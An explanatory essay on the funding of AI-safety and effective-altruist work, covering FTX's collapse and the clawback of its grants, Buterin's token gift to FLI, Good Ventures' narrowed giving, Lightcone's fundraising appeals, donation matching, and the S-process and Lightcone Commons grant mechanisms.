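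The staff were less pleased with the open call. It ran for three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 per cent. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and 18 per cent of those were funded. That is roughly 61 grants, most of the total, so an applicant with a lower first score had almost no chance. Staff had hoped that technology founders outside their networks would propose new organisations, but few did. Three weeks was a short time for someone with a full-time job to hear about the fund and plan an organisation, so the call was probably a harsher test of that hope than it needed to be.

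Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. This comparison overstates regranting's efficiency, though, because the regrantors had taken over most of the work of finding and judging projects from the staff. After the call closed, a researcher who knew no regrantors had no obvious way to seek funding, because the fund didn't publish their names.

By September the fund had committed more than $160 million.

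### Promised money and reclaimed money

In early November 2022, news about Alameda's finances led FTX's customers to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them, because Alameda had been using billions of dollars of their money. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

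Grantees now had two problems. Suppose the fund had promised a researcher $100,000, paid half in June and planned to pay the rest in December. The second $50,000 would never arrive, and she might not even have a claim to it in the bankruptcy, since a promise of a gift is often unenforceable. FTX's creditors might also be entitled to the first $50,000, and if she had already spent it on rent, the grant could leave her in debt.

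Some university researchers lacked money they had been promised, and others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report that the American Bankruptcy Institute summarised (ABI, 2023).

Open Philanthropy invited both groups to apply for help if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruist community. It did not promise to replace grants that recipients wanted to set aside for FTX's creditors, since that would in effect mean paying the creditors itself. It later recorded that its support included $753,162 for individuals who were changing careers, and it made separate grants to organisations.

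Meanwhile, Karnofsky paused most of Open Philanthropy's other grants for the long-term future. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* promised that Open Philanthropy would honour existing commitments and keep considering urgent requests. A pause made sense because the same projects were now competing for much less money, and staff had to work out how far to raise the bar for funding. Some projects that had been worth funding in October would fall below the new bar, so the collapse also hurt people who had never applied to FTX.

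### How a bankrupt company's lawyers recover gifts

When an American company goes bankrupt, a court oversees its estate, meaning whatever property it has left for its creditors. The estate's managers can also sue to recover some of what the company paid out before it failed. Three kinds of payment matter here:

- Payments on existing debts in the last 90 days before bankruptcy. The law tries to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full and leaving the others with nothing.
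- Transfers in the last two years that the company made in order to cheat its creditors.
- Transfers in the last two years for which the company received much less than fair value, if it was insolvent at the time or met one of three related financial tests.

Lawyers call the last two "fraudulent transfers", but the last requires no fraud. A company that gives money to charity gets nothing in return that its creditors could sell, so if the company was insolvent, the estate has a strong claim even if the charity was honest and the donor believed the company was healthy. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years. State law can reach back further, often four years.

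A charity that has spent the money is still liable. Someone the charity paid for work has a better defence, because the law protects later recipients who gave value in good faith and didn't know that the original transfer could be challenged. Soon after the collapse, an Open Philanthropy lawyer wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* that such claims are harder to prove than 90-day claims and tend to target larger or irregular payments.

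Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect churches and charities from some of these claims, but it covers gifts from people, not companies. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone was later a defendant, argued in a forum discussion that Congress should extend it to companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped him much, because the protection doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. The commenter also worried that an insolvent company's owners would give large sums to their favourite causes if charities could always keep the money. That seems a good reason for the law to be strict, although it is hard on charities that have already spent the money on staff.

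### What grantees paid back

FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, according to the court-appointed examiner's report, which Molly summarised for grantees in 2024 in *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate's lawyers sought to recover the largest donations first, and by 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing. They had concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, though some people with grants under $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment.

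| Grantee | Received from FTX | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Repaid all of it |
| Lightcone | about $4 million | Repaid about half after a lawsuit |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another charity | Repaid $625,000 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | Repaid it, less legal and administrative costs |

Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* puts the settlement at $26,786,503 and says that the money either came from FTX originally or was used with the support of the donor who gave it, so new donations wouldn't pay for the settlement. About $22.5 million came from the American charity and the rest from its British sister charity. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the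 American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on a thread by Habryka thought the claim to the 2018 money was weak, because FTX's companies had paid it more than four years before the bankruptcy and Alameda may have been solvent then.

GiveWell had already passed its grant on to health charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary, the New Venture Fund, each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell paid from its own unrestricted funds so that nobody would pursue the health charities.

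Before anyone asked for the money back, the research group ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its grant belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to replace it. It also said it might reconsider if FTX's customers got all their money back. In 2024 the estate announced that most customers would receive more than their accounts had been worth in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy, though cryptocurrency prices had risen since and many would have been richer if they had kept their coins. ARC still returned the grant. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced that it had also returned everything it received from FTX.

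Lightcone couldn't do the same. FTX had paid it between March and October 2022, and by the time of the collapse Lightcone had spent nearly all the money on offices, LessWrong and a related research forum. Habryka says that he offered the estate about $700,000 of Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued. The estate's claim of about $5 million included a $1 million deposit that FTX had made towards Lightcone's purchase of a hotel. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. When the company holding the deposit tried to return it, nobody at FTX answered.

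Habryka had ignored some of the estate's earlier letters because all the lawyers he interviewed advised him to, and he now thinks their advice was probably wrong. Lightcone eventually returned about half of its FTX funding and spent the equivalent of another 15 per cent on legal fees. It had to find this money a year or two after receiving the funding, when it had already spent most of it.

A commenter argued in the creditors' favor that a charity has at least done some of the work it wanted to do when it spends a donation, while FTX's customers got nothing from the money. This is fair if the charity would have chosen to do that work at that price. But FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and some of the spending made sense only if more money was coming.

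The estate had until November 2024 to sue. In *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, Molly told American grantees that they were probably safe if nobody had sued them by then and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment didn't extend the deadline. One recipient, who thought his grant had always been too small to pursue, then donated the whole amount to global health charities. PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* that the estate asked a court in October 2023 for information about $6.5 million the Center for AI Safety had received.

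### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) an even larger fortune in May 2021. The anonymous creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all its tokens without asking him, as a publicity stunt. The price then soared. Buterin destroyed most of his tokens and gave much of the rest to charity. FLI valued its share at about $665.8 million, more than sixty times what Musk had pledged to it in 2015.

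A value like this is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, and a large seller can't get that price. On many cryptocurrency exchanges, traders buy from and sell to a shared pool of tokens and dollars. The exchange sets the price so that the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Ignoring fees, a seller receives:

cash = N × L / (N + L)

Here N is the value of the tokens at the price before the sale and L is the number of dollars in the pool. If the pool held $50 million and FLI sold everything at once, it would get about $46.5 million, or 7 cents on the dollar. If it sold $5 million of tokens and waited for other traders to restore the price before selling more, it would get about 91 cents on the dollar. But the price could fall while FLI waited, and the price of Shiba Inu did fall sharply within days of Buterin's gifts.

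FLI raised far more than it would have by selling the whole gift at once. Buterin has put the proceeds at about $500 million, roughly three quarters of the gift's nominal value, and says he had expected only a small fraction of that.

FLI used the money to start a $25 million programme of research grants in 2021 and to fund fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and young researchers working on AI safety. It has also paid for research on nuclear war and expanded its policy work in Brussels and Washington. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

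FLI's listed grants for 2025 come to $7.08 million. At that rate, $500 million would last about 70 years, but FLI also pays for its own staff and campaigns, so the money will run out much sooner. In early 2022, the Future Fund was committing about $7 million every week. By Tallinn's argument for giving before human-level AI arrives, FLI has been slow, but it could still make grants in 2025, three years after the Future Fund had stopped.

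The two donors also gave up control at different times. FLI owned the tokens as soon as Buterin transferred them, and he attached no conditions. He has since said he is uneasy about FLI's turn towards political campaigning, but he can't take the money back or redirect it. Bankman-Fried never gave the Future Fund a large endowment. It was part of his foundation and relied on continuing funding from his companies, so when they failed, it couldn't pay its outstanding grants.

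An endowment alone wouldn't have saved the Future Fund. If Bankman-Fried had put $1 billion into an independent charity in February 2022, grantees would have had a funder with more money and a better defense, but the FTX estate could still have sued the charity for the whole sum. Buterin's fortune was harder to turn into cash than Bankman-Fried's, but much safer for a charity to accept, because he owned his tokens outright and could pay everything he owed.

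### Should anyone have seen it coming?

Some critics think effective altruists should have recognized the danger before FTX collapsed. Soon after the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people at the Future Fund had missed a threat to the fund's own existence, despite being as close to it as anyone could be, and he therefore doubted their ability to predict threats to humanity. Time reported in 2023 that several leaders of the movement had heard warnings years earlier. A group of Alameda's early staff had quit in 2018, complaining that Bankman-Fried was reckless and dishonest in business, and some of them had shared their concerns with people who later worked with him or took his money.

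The usual reply is that professional investors missed the fraud too. Firms such as Sequoia Capital had put nearly $2 billion into FTX, and they had more access to its accounts than any charity and more reason to read them. The warnings of 2018 also couldn't have been about stolen deposits at FTX, because FTX didn't exist yet. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the crime. Effective Ventures didn't publish the details, and it acknowledged that people had concerns beyond whether anyone had known.

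These replies are convincing about the fraud, but less so about the warnings. An investor who buys shares in a dishonest company can lose only what they paid, and holds shares in many other companies. A charity can lose more than it received because of legal fees, and its reputation also makes the donor look better. So a charity should worry about a donor's honesty at least as much as an investor does, and MacAskill and Beckstead did more than accept Bankman-Fried's money, since they joined his foundation.

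Even without detecting the fraud, people could have seen that a young cryptocurrency exchange might fail. Spreading grants among many organisations didn't reduce this risk, because they would all lose the same donor on the same day. If a charity had put the chance of failure within two years at 10 per cent, it would still usually have been right to accept $1 million, since nine times out of ten it could do $1 million of good work. But it should have been slow to sign leases or hire people in expectation of a second million that hadn't arrived. Such foresight wouldn't have kept much of FTX's money out of AI safety, but it would have made the collapse less painful.

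Cowen's argument about predicting catastrophe seems weaker. The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on skill at judging individual businessmen, and many people who make it never dealt with FTX. Cowen's argument does count against trusting a small circle of friends to oversee one another, which is the fault organisations have done most to correct.

Effective Ventures says it now checks donors more rigorously, has hired more lawyers and has changed how its two charities work together. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over one to two years, each with its own board, so that a claim against one should no longer threaten the others. The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy separated their leadership. One commenter on the Lightcone lawsuit suggested making legal protection for large corporate gifts depend on a proper audit of the donor, but Congress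 hasn't adopted anything like this.

FTX's collapse gave Good Ventures more influence over organisations that had relied on both FTX and Open Philanthropy. Better checks on donors don't reduce that influence, because they don't give a charity more donors to choose from.

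## Lightcone Infrastructure: public appeals after the largest donor withdrew

Lightcone, which had to return about half of its FTX money, lost another of its three main funders in June 2024. Good Ventures decided to stop paying for several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including Lightcone's. Since then Lightcone has depended heavily on public appeals, and in December 2025 it warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

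### A website and a hotel

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. According to Lightcone, the site was nearly dead by 2016 because its software was outdated and it had no dedicated moderators. Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017 and recruited a small team, which also started a forum for technical research on AI alignment. Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the Berkeley hotel that FTX's deposit was meant to help buy, and spent about $6 million renovating it. The hotel is now Lighthaven, a campus for conferences, training programmes and resident researchers.

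Lightcone Infrastructure reported that it used $3.1 million of donations in 2025:

| Use | Donations needed |
| --- | --- |
| Lighthaven ($3.6 million of costs, less $3.2 million of revenue) | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Mortgage interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |

The campus nearly pays for itself, but LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, and Habryka has estimated that advertisements would bring in about $40,000. One donor wondered why a discussion forum and a conference centre needed charity, since there are plenty of both. Another reader replied that running a forum without advertising avoids bad incentives but means it needs donations.

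The Survival and Flourishing Fund still supports Lightcone, but about half of the fund's recommenders usually have to stay out of the decision because they are friends with Lightcone's staff. Tallinn also helped Lightcone pay its settlement with FTX's estate by advancing it money from future grants. Until he has recovered $1.29 million, he will pay only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone.

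### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced it would stop funding a few "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. It had added causes so quickly that its leaders no longer had time to engage with all of them. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

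The announcement didn't list the areas. When Berger shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures*, a commenter listed those they knew of: gene editing, the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", meaning whether AI systems could matter morally. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* adds policy groups willing to work with the political right and "rationalist community building", the category that ruled out funding for Lightcone.

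Moskovitz answered critics at length in the forum thread and objected when they reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. Every cause took some of his energy, which was more limited than his money. For example, he had long thought about insect welfare but was not convinced that insects deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did. He would rather someone who felt strongly about insects took over that funding.

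Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later, and the public held him responsible too. In 2019 he had funded a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed Moskovitz anyway. He was tired of learning that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. Reputation also mattered, because he worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films.

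Moskovitz first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but he couldn't tell in advance which grants he would regret. He then excluded whole areas, accepting that this cruder approach would lose some good projects.

Berger said that Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend work in these areas to other donors and were looking for new ones, in reply to an anonymous commenter who had heard that staff had been told to stop. This made little immediate difference to Lightcone. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants, later said that Good Ventures' exit meant Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but guessed that the value of extra money fell off 3 to 10 times more steeply there than at many other grantees, partly because users write most of the content. So Lightcone might have received less even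 if Good Ventures had stayed.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider right-of-centre AI policy and some research on the long-term future case by case. Berger didn't mention the rationalist community in the update.

### A donor's right to choose

Habryka called the new policy a blacklist. He argued that Lightcone and Good Ventures both wanted to reduce the risk from AI, but that Good Ventures had excluded Lightcone because of its methods and associations instead of judging its results. He expected other grantees to learn which conclusions were safe to reach. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode, he added that a project now had to be obviously harmless to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

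Habryka also thought the cuts would cost the field money, since unusual ideas had attracted donors such as Tallinn and Buterin. Moskovitz found this implausible, and suspected that a less eccentric movement could have attracted many more donors. Tallinn's history supports half of Habryka's argument. Yudkowsky's strange blog posts did win Tallinn over, but that happened years before Open Philanthropy existed, so the posts didn't depend on Moskovitz's money.

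The simplest reply to Habryka is that the money belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna. *An Opinionated Review*, though critical, considered it fair for Moskovitz not to fund what he didn't want to defend. A commenter on Berger's post thought it healthier for projects to depend on people who wholeheartedly believe in them. This seems right, and it is also good for grantees, because a donor with doubts may leave at the first scandal.

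But a donor's right to choose what to fund doesn't settle how it should leave. Another commenter compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American employers must give more notice than for a single dismissal, because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. When the main donor leaves an area, its grantees likewise all turn to the same few remaining donors. Good Ventures told the affected grantees before its announcement, and Berger apologised for the surprise. But Good Ventures didn't publish a list, which made it harder for other donors to see where they were needed. Moskovitz said he gave few details because critics turned each one into another argument. His reason is understandable, but the lack of detail left grantees to find new donors without much help.

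One reader suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and have no further say in how it was spent. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his staff convinced him that the public would still hold him responsible. Habryka agreed that such a gift wouldn't protect Moskovitz's reputation. He had argued for one for years anyway, because it would have created another real decision-maker, but he now thought it was too late. Moskovitz said he might reconsider in some years if the field couldn't find other donors.

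### The appeal of December 2025

Lightcone had already appealed to the public for donations in late 2024. It asked for $3 million, including two years' mortgage interest, and raised just over $2 million. Grants arranged by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 kept it from having to borrow against a property it owns next to Lighthaven.

By December 2025 it had less than a month's spending in the bank. It needed about $2 million for 2026 and was seeking $3 million. Habryka explained what each amount would mean:

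| Amount raised | What Lightcone expected to do |
| --- | --- |
| Less than $1.4 million | Close, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's archive |
| $1.4 million | Survive by mortgaging the neighbouring property |
| $2 million | Carry on as before, with one or two new staff and another large project |
| $3 million | Try out more people and projects, and build up a reserve |

Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, only 4 per cent above the level at which Lightcone expected to shut down. The real total may be higher, because donors can also give by other routes, particularly for gifts of cryptocurrency or shares in private companies, so it is hard to say whether the appeal did worse than the previous year's.

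With a threshold like this, the value of a gift depends heavily on what others give. A thousand dollars could matter far more if the total is close to $1.4 million than if it is close to $3 million. Donors also had some reason to doubt the warning, since Lightcone had fallen a third short the year before and institutions had then filled the gap. But the EA Infrastructure Fund was changing its leadership, and Habryka didn't expect it to help again.

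Many donors gave because they used LessWrong, without closely comparing Lightcone with other charities. The site had about 4.2 million visitors in 2025, so 50 cents from each would have covered Lightcone's needs, but any one visitor can read for free and leave others to pay. A researcher who had met a co-author at Lighthaven felt that giving less than $1,000 would be taking advantage of other donors, but was short of money after a move and a large medical bill. Habryka, whose organisation might have been about to close, advised a symbolic gift. He thought the researcher's savings would do more good by helping them stay sane as the financial rewards for building powerful AI grew.

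### Does matching bring in new money?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to add 12.5 cents to each dollar Lightcone raised, up to $2.6 million in donations. Lightcone had asked for 25 cents, but the other 12.5 cents went towards repaying Tallinn's advance. Other charities, including MIRI, could offer to match donations dollar for dollar. Such offers suggest that a gift does twice as much good as usual, which is true only under certain conditions.

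Suppose a funder matches donations to a charity dollar for dollar, up to $1 million, and Ana is thinking of giving $1,000.

| What happens if Ana doesn't give | What her $1,000 adds to the charity's income |
| --- | --- |
| The funder pays the full $1 million anyway | $1,000 |
| Donations stay below $1 million, and the unclaimed money lapses | $2,000 |
| Other donors claim the whole $1 million without her | $1,000 |

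In the first case, the match is only a way of presenting a gift that the funder has already decided to make. In the second it is real, but the funder can spend the unclaimed money on something else. If that other use does v times as much good per dollar as the charity, then each dollar Ana gives is worth:

1 + r × p × (1 − v)

Here r is the matching rate and p is the chance that her dollar draws matching money that would otherwise go unclaimed. If the rate is one to one, p is 50 per cent and the funder's next choice is 80 per cent as good as the charity (v = 0.8), the result is 1.1, so the offer to double her gift raises its value by a tenth. If Ana thinks the funder's next choice is better than the charity, v is more than 1 and the match makes her gift worth less than it would be without one.

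MIRI's appeal, which ran until the end of 2025, shows how p can change. MIRI raised $1.8 million from small donors and claimed all $1.6 million of its match. In hindsight, nobody who gave less than about $200,000 affected the match, because the other donations would have been enough to claim it all. But MIRI received $1,287,584 on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year, so it had only about half a million dollars before Christmas. A donor in mid-December therefore had good reason to think that most of the match would lapse. Together, the donors secured $1.6 million that MIRI might otherwise have lost.

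Lightcone's less impressive offer was probably worth more to an individual donor. Unless Lightcone received another $1.1 million by other routes, it never reached the $2.6 million limit, so every eligible dollar brought in an extra 12.5 cents and reduced Lightcone's debt to Tallinn by 12.5 cents.

A match might also persuade people to give who otherwise wouldn't. About 350 people donated to MIRI, and the 195 new donors among them gave 38 per cent of the money. The match may have attracted some of them, but so may *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling book about AI that Yudkowsky and Soares had published that autumn. The rush in the last week is also weak evidence that the match worked, because the American tax year ended on the same day as the match. A charity could test the effect by mentioning a match to a random half of its mailing list and comparing what the two halves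 give.

Money raised by one charity may come at another's expense. An Australian reader of Lightcone's appeal planned to split a few thousand dollars between Lightcone and MIRI, which were both raising money in the same month with matches from the same fund. If a more generous match leads such a donor to shift money from one to the other, the field receives no more from the donor, although it may receive more from the match.

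MIRI's total fell short of its $6 million target. In January a donor offered $2.9 million to complete it, and Moskovitz later gave $10 million. Unlike a donor who matches donations, one who completes a target gives less when the public gives more. If the January donor would have covered any shortfall, each extra $1,000 from the public in December would only have saved that donor $1,000. But the donor may have offered to help because 350 other people had already given.

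### What small donors can do

Small donors gave MIRI much less than Moskovitz did, but their money has some advantages over his. One comes from an American rule that limits how much of a single donor's money counts as public support. Suppose a charity receives $3 million, including $2 million from one person. It needs about $1 million of public support to keep its status as a public charity, and only $60,000 of the large gift counts. The charity passes if the other $1 million comes from 1,000 people who give $1,000 each, because all of that money counts. If a second rich donor gives the $1 million instead, the charity has only $120,000 of public support and fails.

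Small donors can also make a group more independent and make that independence easier to see. A group with a thousand donors will hardly notice if one leaves over something it has published. This is valuable for organisations that criticise AI companies or advise governments about them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor. The fund favoured projects that could cite the support of more than 2,000 people as evidence of their independence from large funders and the industry. In 2025 it distributed $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $700 each. Longview's staff, rather than the donors, chose the projects, and the staff mostly work for people who give more than $100,000.

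Habryka also wants to avoid depending on staff at the leading AI companies. He would prefer that they never provide more than about 40 per cent of Lightcone's money, although he makes an exception for safety researchers at Google DeepMind, whom he considers more independent. A reader argued that relying on 20 employees who disagree with one another would be much safer than relying on a single foundation. Habryka agreed, and said he deeply regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy. But he thought people in the same social circle tend to change their minds together, so 20 donors might all leave over the same disagreement.

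Practical obstacles affect small donors more. The service that Lightcone first recommended to British donors charges £2,000 on any gift below £102,000. A cheaper one has a minimum fee of $250, which is still a quarter of a $1,000 gift. Some donors abroad offered to swap donations instead. A German could give $3,000 to a health charity and deduct it from tax at home, while someone who had planned to support that charity would give the same amount to Lightcone.

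Small donors without time to compare charities would normally use a pooled fund, but two of the main ones closed or began closing in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, stopped accepting new donations and set 30 September as the cut-off for gifts already on their way. Longview decided that running a public fund well took too much time and that it was better at advising major donors. The fund's $1.5 million in 2025 was only about 3 per cent of the money Longview directed that year.

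Longview pointed its donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, run by Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give more and better. But that fund had been relying on the two funds that were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, its researchers approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's nuclear weapons policy fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. If that fund passes, it will probably receive some of the money donors have given since October. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

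Donors who don't want to wait can give to the Transformative AI Fund or to a fund run by Founders Pledge. Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated either one yet. Longview still runs a fund for work on advanced AI, but offers it only to people giving more than $100,000.

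## Lightcone Commons: opening the S-process to many funders

Two years after Good Ventures stopped paying for rationalist community building, Moskovitz began giving through two programmes that rationalists had designed. He joined Tallinn as a second funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, providing $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. The other $34.10 million was slightly less than the 2025 total, so all of the growth came from Moskovitz. He also planned to give about $5 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in July 2026 to let many donors use the S-process together.

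### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The round was larger than planned. In April the Survival and Flourishing Fund had named only Tallinn as its funder and expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million through the main round's three tracks. Applications also grew, from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. With the twelve recommenders the fund had planned for, each would direct an average of $5.3 million, or about $175,000 for each of the 30 hours of work the fund told them to expect.

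Zach Stein-Perlman, a recommender in the Main track, criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* while the round was still running. Recommenders had to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and score each from 0 to 4 for interest. They also had to enter evaluations of at least 50. The required work took much more than 30 hours, and doing it well took longer. The applications were so long that Stein-Perlman thinks he read none in full, and he says recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

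Ethan Ashkie, whose company runs the fund, replied with corrections:

| Stein-Perlman's complaint | Ashkie's reply |
| --- | --- |
| The software regularly deleted recommenders' changes | The edit log showed one note that had reverted to an old version and three that had lost text, all recoverable |
| A bug made the first scoring task impossible to finish | It affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it |
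| AI gave the applications confusing names | People chose the names by hand |
| Recommenders had no good way to divide the work | They could mark their interests and claim applications to investigate |
| Decisions take five months | Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May |

The corrections make the software look better than it did in Stein-Perlman's account, but they barely change the picture of the workload. Ashkie said the required tasks were the same as in 2025, apart from 80 more applications to skim. He also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where a proposal can exceed 100 pages, had found the fund's form easy by comparison.

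A less visible problem was that some recommenders' value curves didn't represent their opinions. One experienced recommender had entered curves on which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. In the earlier straight-line example, an applicant gets 60 per cent of the most it could use. An applicant that could use $5 million would therefore get $3 million, but only $1.02 million if its curve stopped at $1.7 million. A recommender from the round replied that they might be the person in question and that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticisms.

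Stein-Perlman also thought recommenders paid too little attention to whether their grants would just replace money from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support projects it won't fund. The software didn't prompt recommenders to check this, and the fund didn't train them to.

Mowshowitz, a recommender for the fourth time, considered the specific criticisms valid. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he reports that he sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours on a round and still felt short of time, even though he already knew many of the applicants. He thought that nobody could keep more than 200 applications in mind and that the process was breaking down. He also found the projects much better than before. In 2021 he had found good projects scarcer than money, but now he would have been happy to see his choices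 get vastly more money than the round had.

Both men still thought the fund did more good than harm. Before the grants were final, Stein-Perlman guessed that they would achieve more than half as much as a better process could with the same budget. But if better tools and more staff time could make a $63 million round even a tenth more effective, they would be worth over $6 million a year.

### Advocacy and public statements

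During the round the fund also tried to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. Stein-Perlman found its new eligibility policies confusing. He thought they wasted the time of recommenders who had evaluated such projects, left applicants uncertain and might rule out good grants. Another recommender wrote that the fund had suggested waiting until it had a final policy in September before writing about their main concern, which may have been the same dispute.

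The round had an advisory panel, whose advice was not binding, and one grantee lost its recommendation over its public statements.

A donor can have good reasons to treat advocacy differently from research. An advocate's statements reflect on the people who pay for them, as Moskovitz had learned from his grant in San Francisco. A round can also end up funding one side of a political argument without anyone deciding to, because each recommender sees only a few deserving groups. But a limit on advocacy funding overrides the main advantage of the S-process, which is that one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a group funded. It also comes too late if applicants learn of it after applying.

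Withdrawing a recommendation over a group's public statements also affects other applicants. They can't easily know which statements would lose them funding, so the careful ones will avoid saying anything that comes close. This matters little to a laboratory, but a campaign group has to say things in public that some people dislike.

### Funding orders and shared costs

Stein-Perlman hoped that the fund's donors would move to Habryka's new platform if it proved better. The platform, described in the launch post *Lightcone Commons*, drops many of the requirements that recommenders had complained about. Its recommenders, called evaluators, don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and can stick to subjects they know. They can also recommend people who never applied. Applicants answer four questions and don't need a speculation grant first. They can be individuals, companies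 or groups that lobby, though each funder decides which of these to support.

The platform is also meant to stop donors from waiting for one another to pay, as Ana and Ben had reason to do. Lightcone Commons contrasts such donors with investors, who want to be the first to invest in a good company because early shares are cheap.

Each participant enters a funding order, the order in which they would hand out money if they were the only funder. A donor might fund project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until another dollar would do as much good at Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Donors can include evaluators in their orders as well as projects. A donor who trusts Alice most would fund her recommendations until they are only as good as Bob's, and then fund both. Habryka expects a round to take two or three hours for a donor who brings a trusted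 evaluator, about 10 for one who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects directly.

When several people want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest.

Ana and Ben's choices show the effect. They have $200,000 each, and both want project Q to get its first $100,000. When the program took turns, Ben paid for all of Q, and Ana spent everything on P. Now each pays half:

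| | Ana pays | Ben pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Q | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| R | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

As with Mowshowitz's common pot, Ben can still add $50,000 to R by pretending that Q is worthless and leaving Ana to pay for it. This is half of what he could add when they took turns.

The new rule also tempts Ana, who had no reason to lie before because Ben was already paying for Q. If she hides her interest, P gets another $50,000 at R's expense. The next table gives the good done in each case, by each person's own numbers:

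| | Ben is honest | Ben hides his interest in Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana is honest | Ana 1.75 million, Ben 1.65 million | Ana 1.6 million, Ben 1.9 million |
| Ana hides her interest in Q | Ana 1.9 million, Ben 1.4 million | Ana 1.3 million, Ben 1.0 million |

Ana does best by hiding if Ben is honest, and by being honest if he hides, because nobody pays for Q if they both hide. The same is true for Ben. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one of them can convincingly refuse to pay for Q, the other does best by paying for it.

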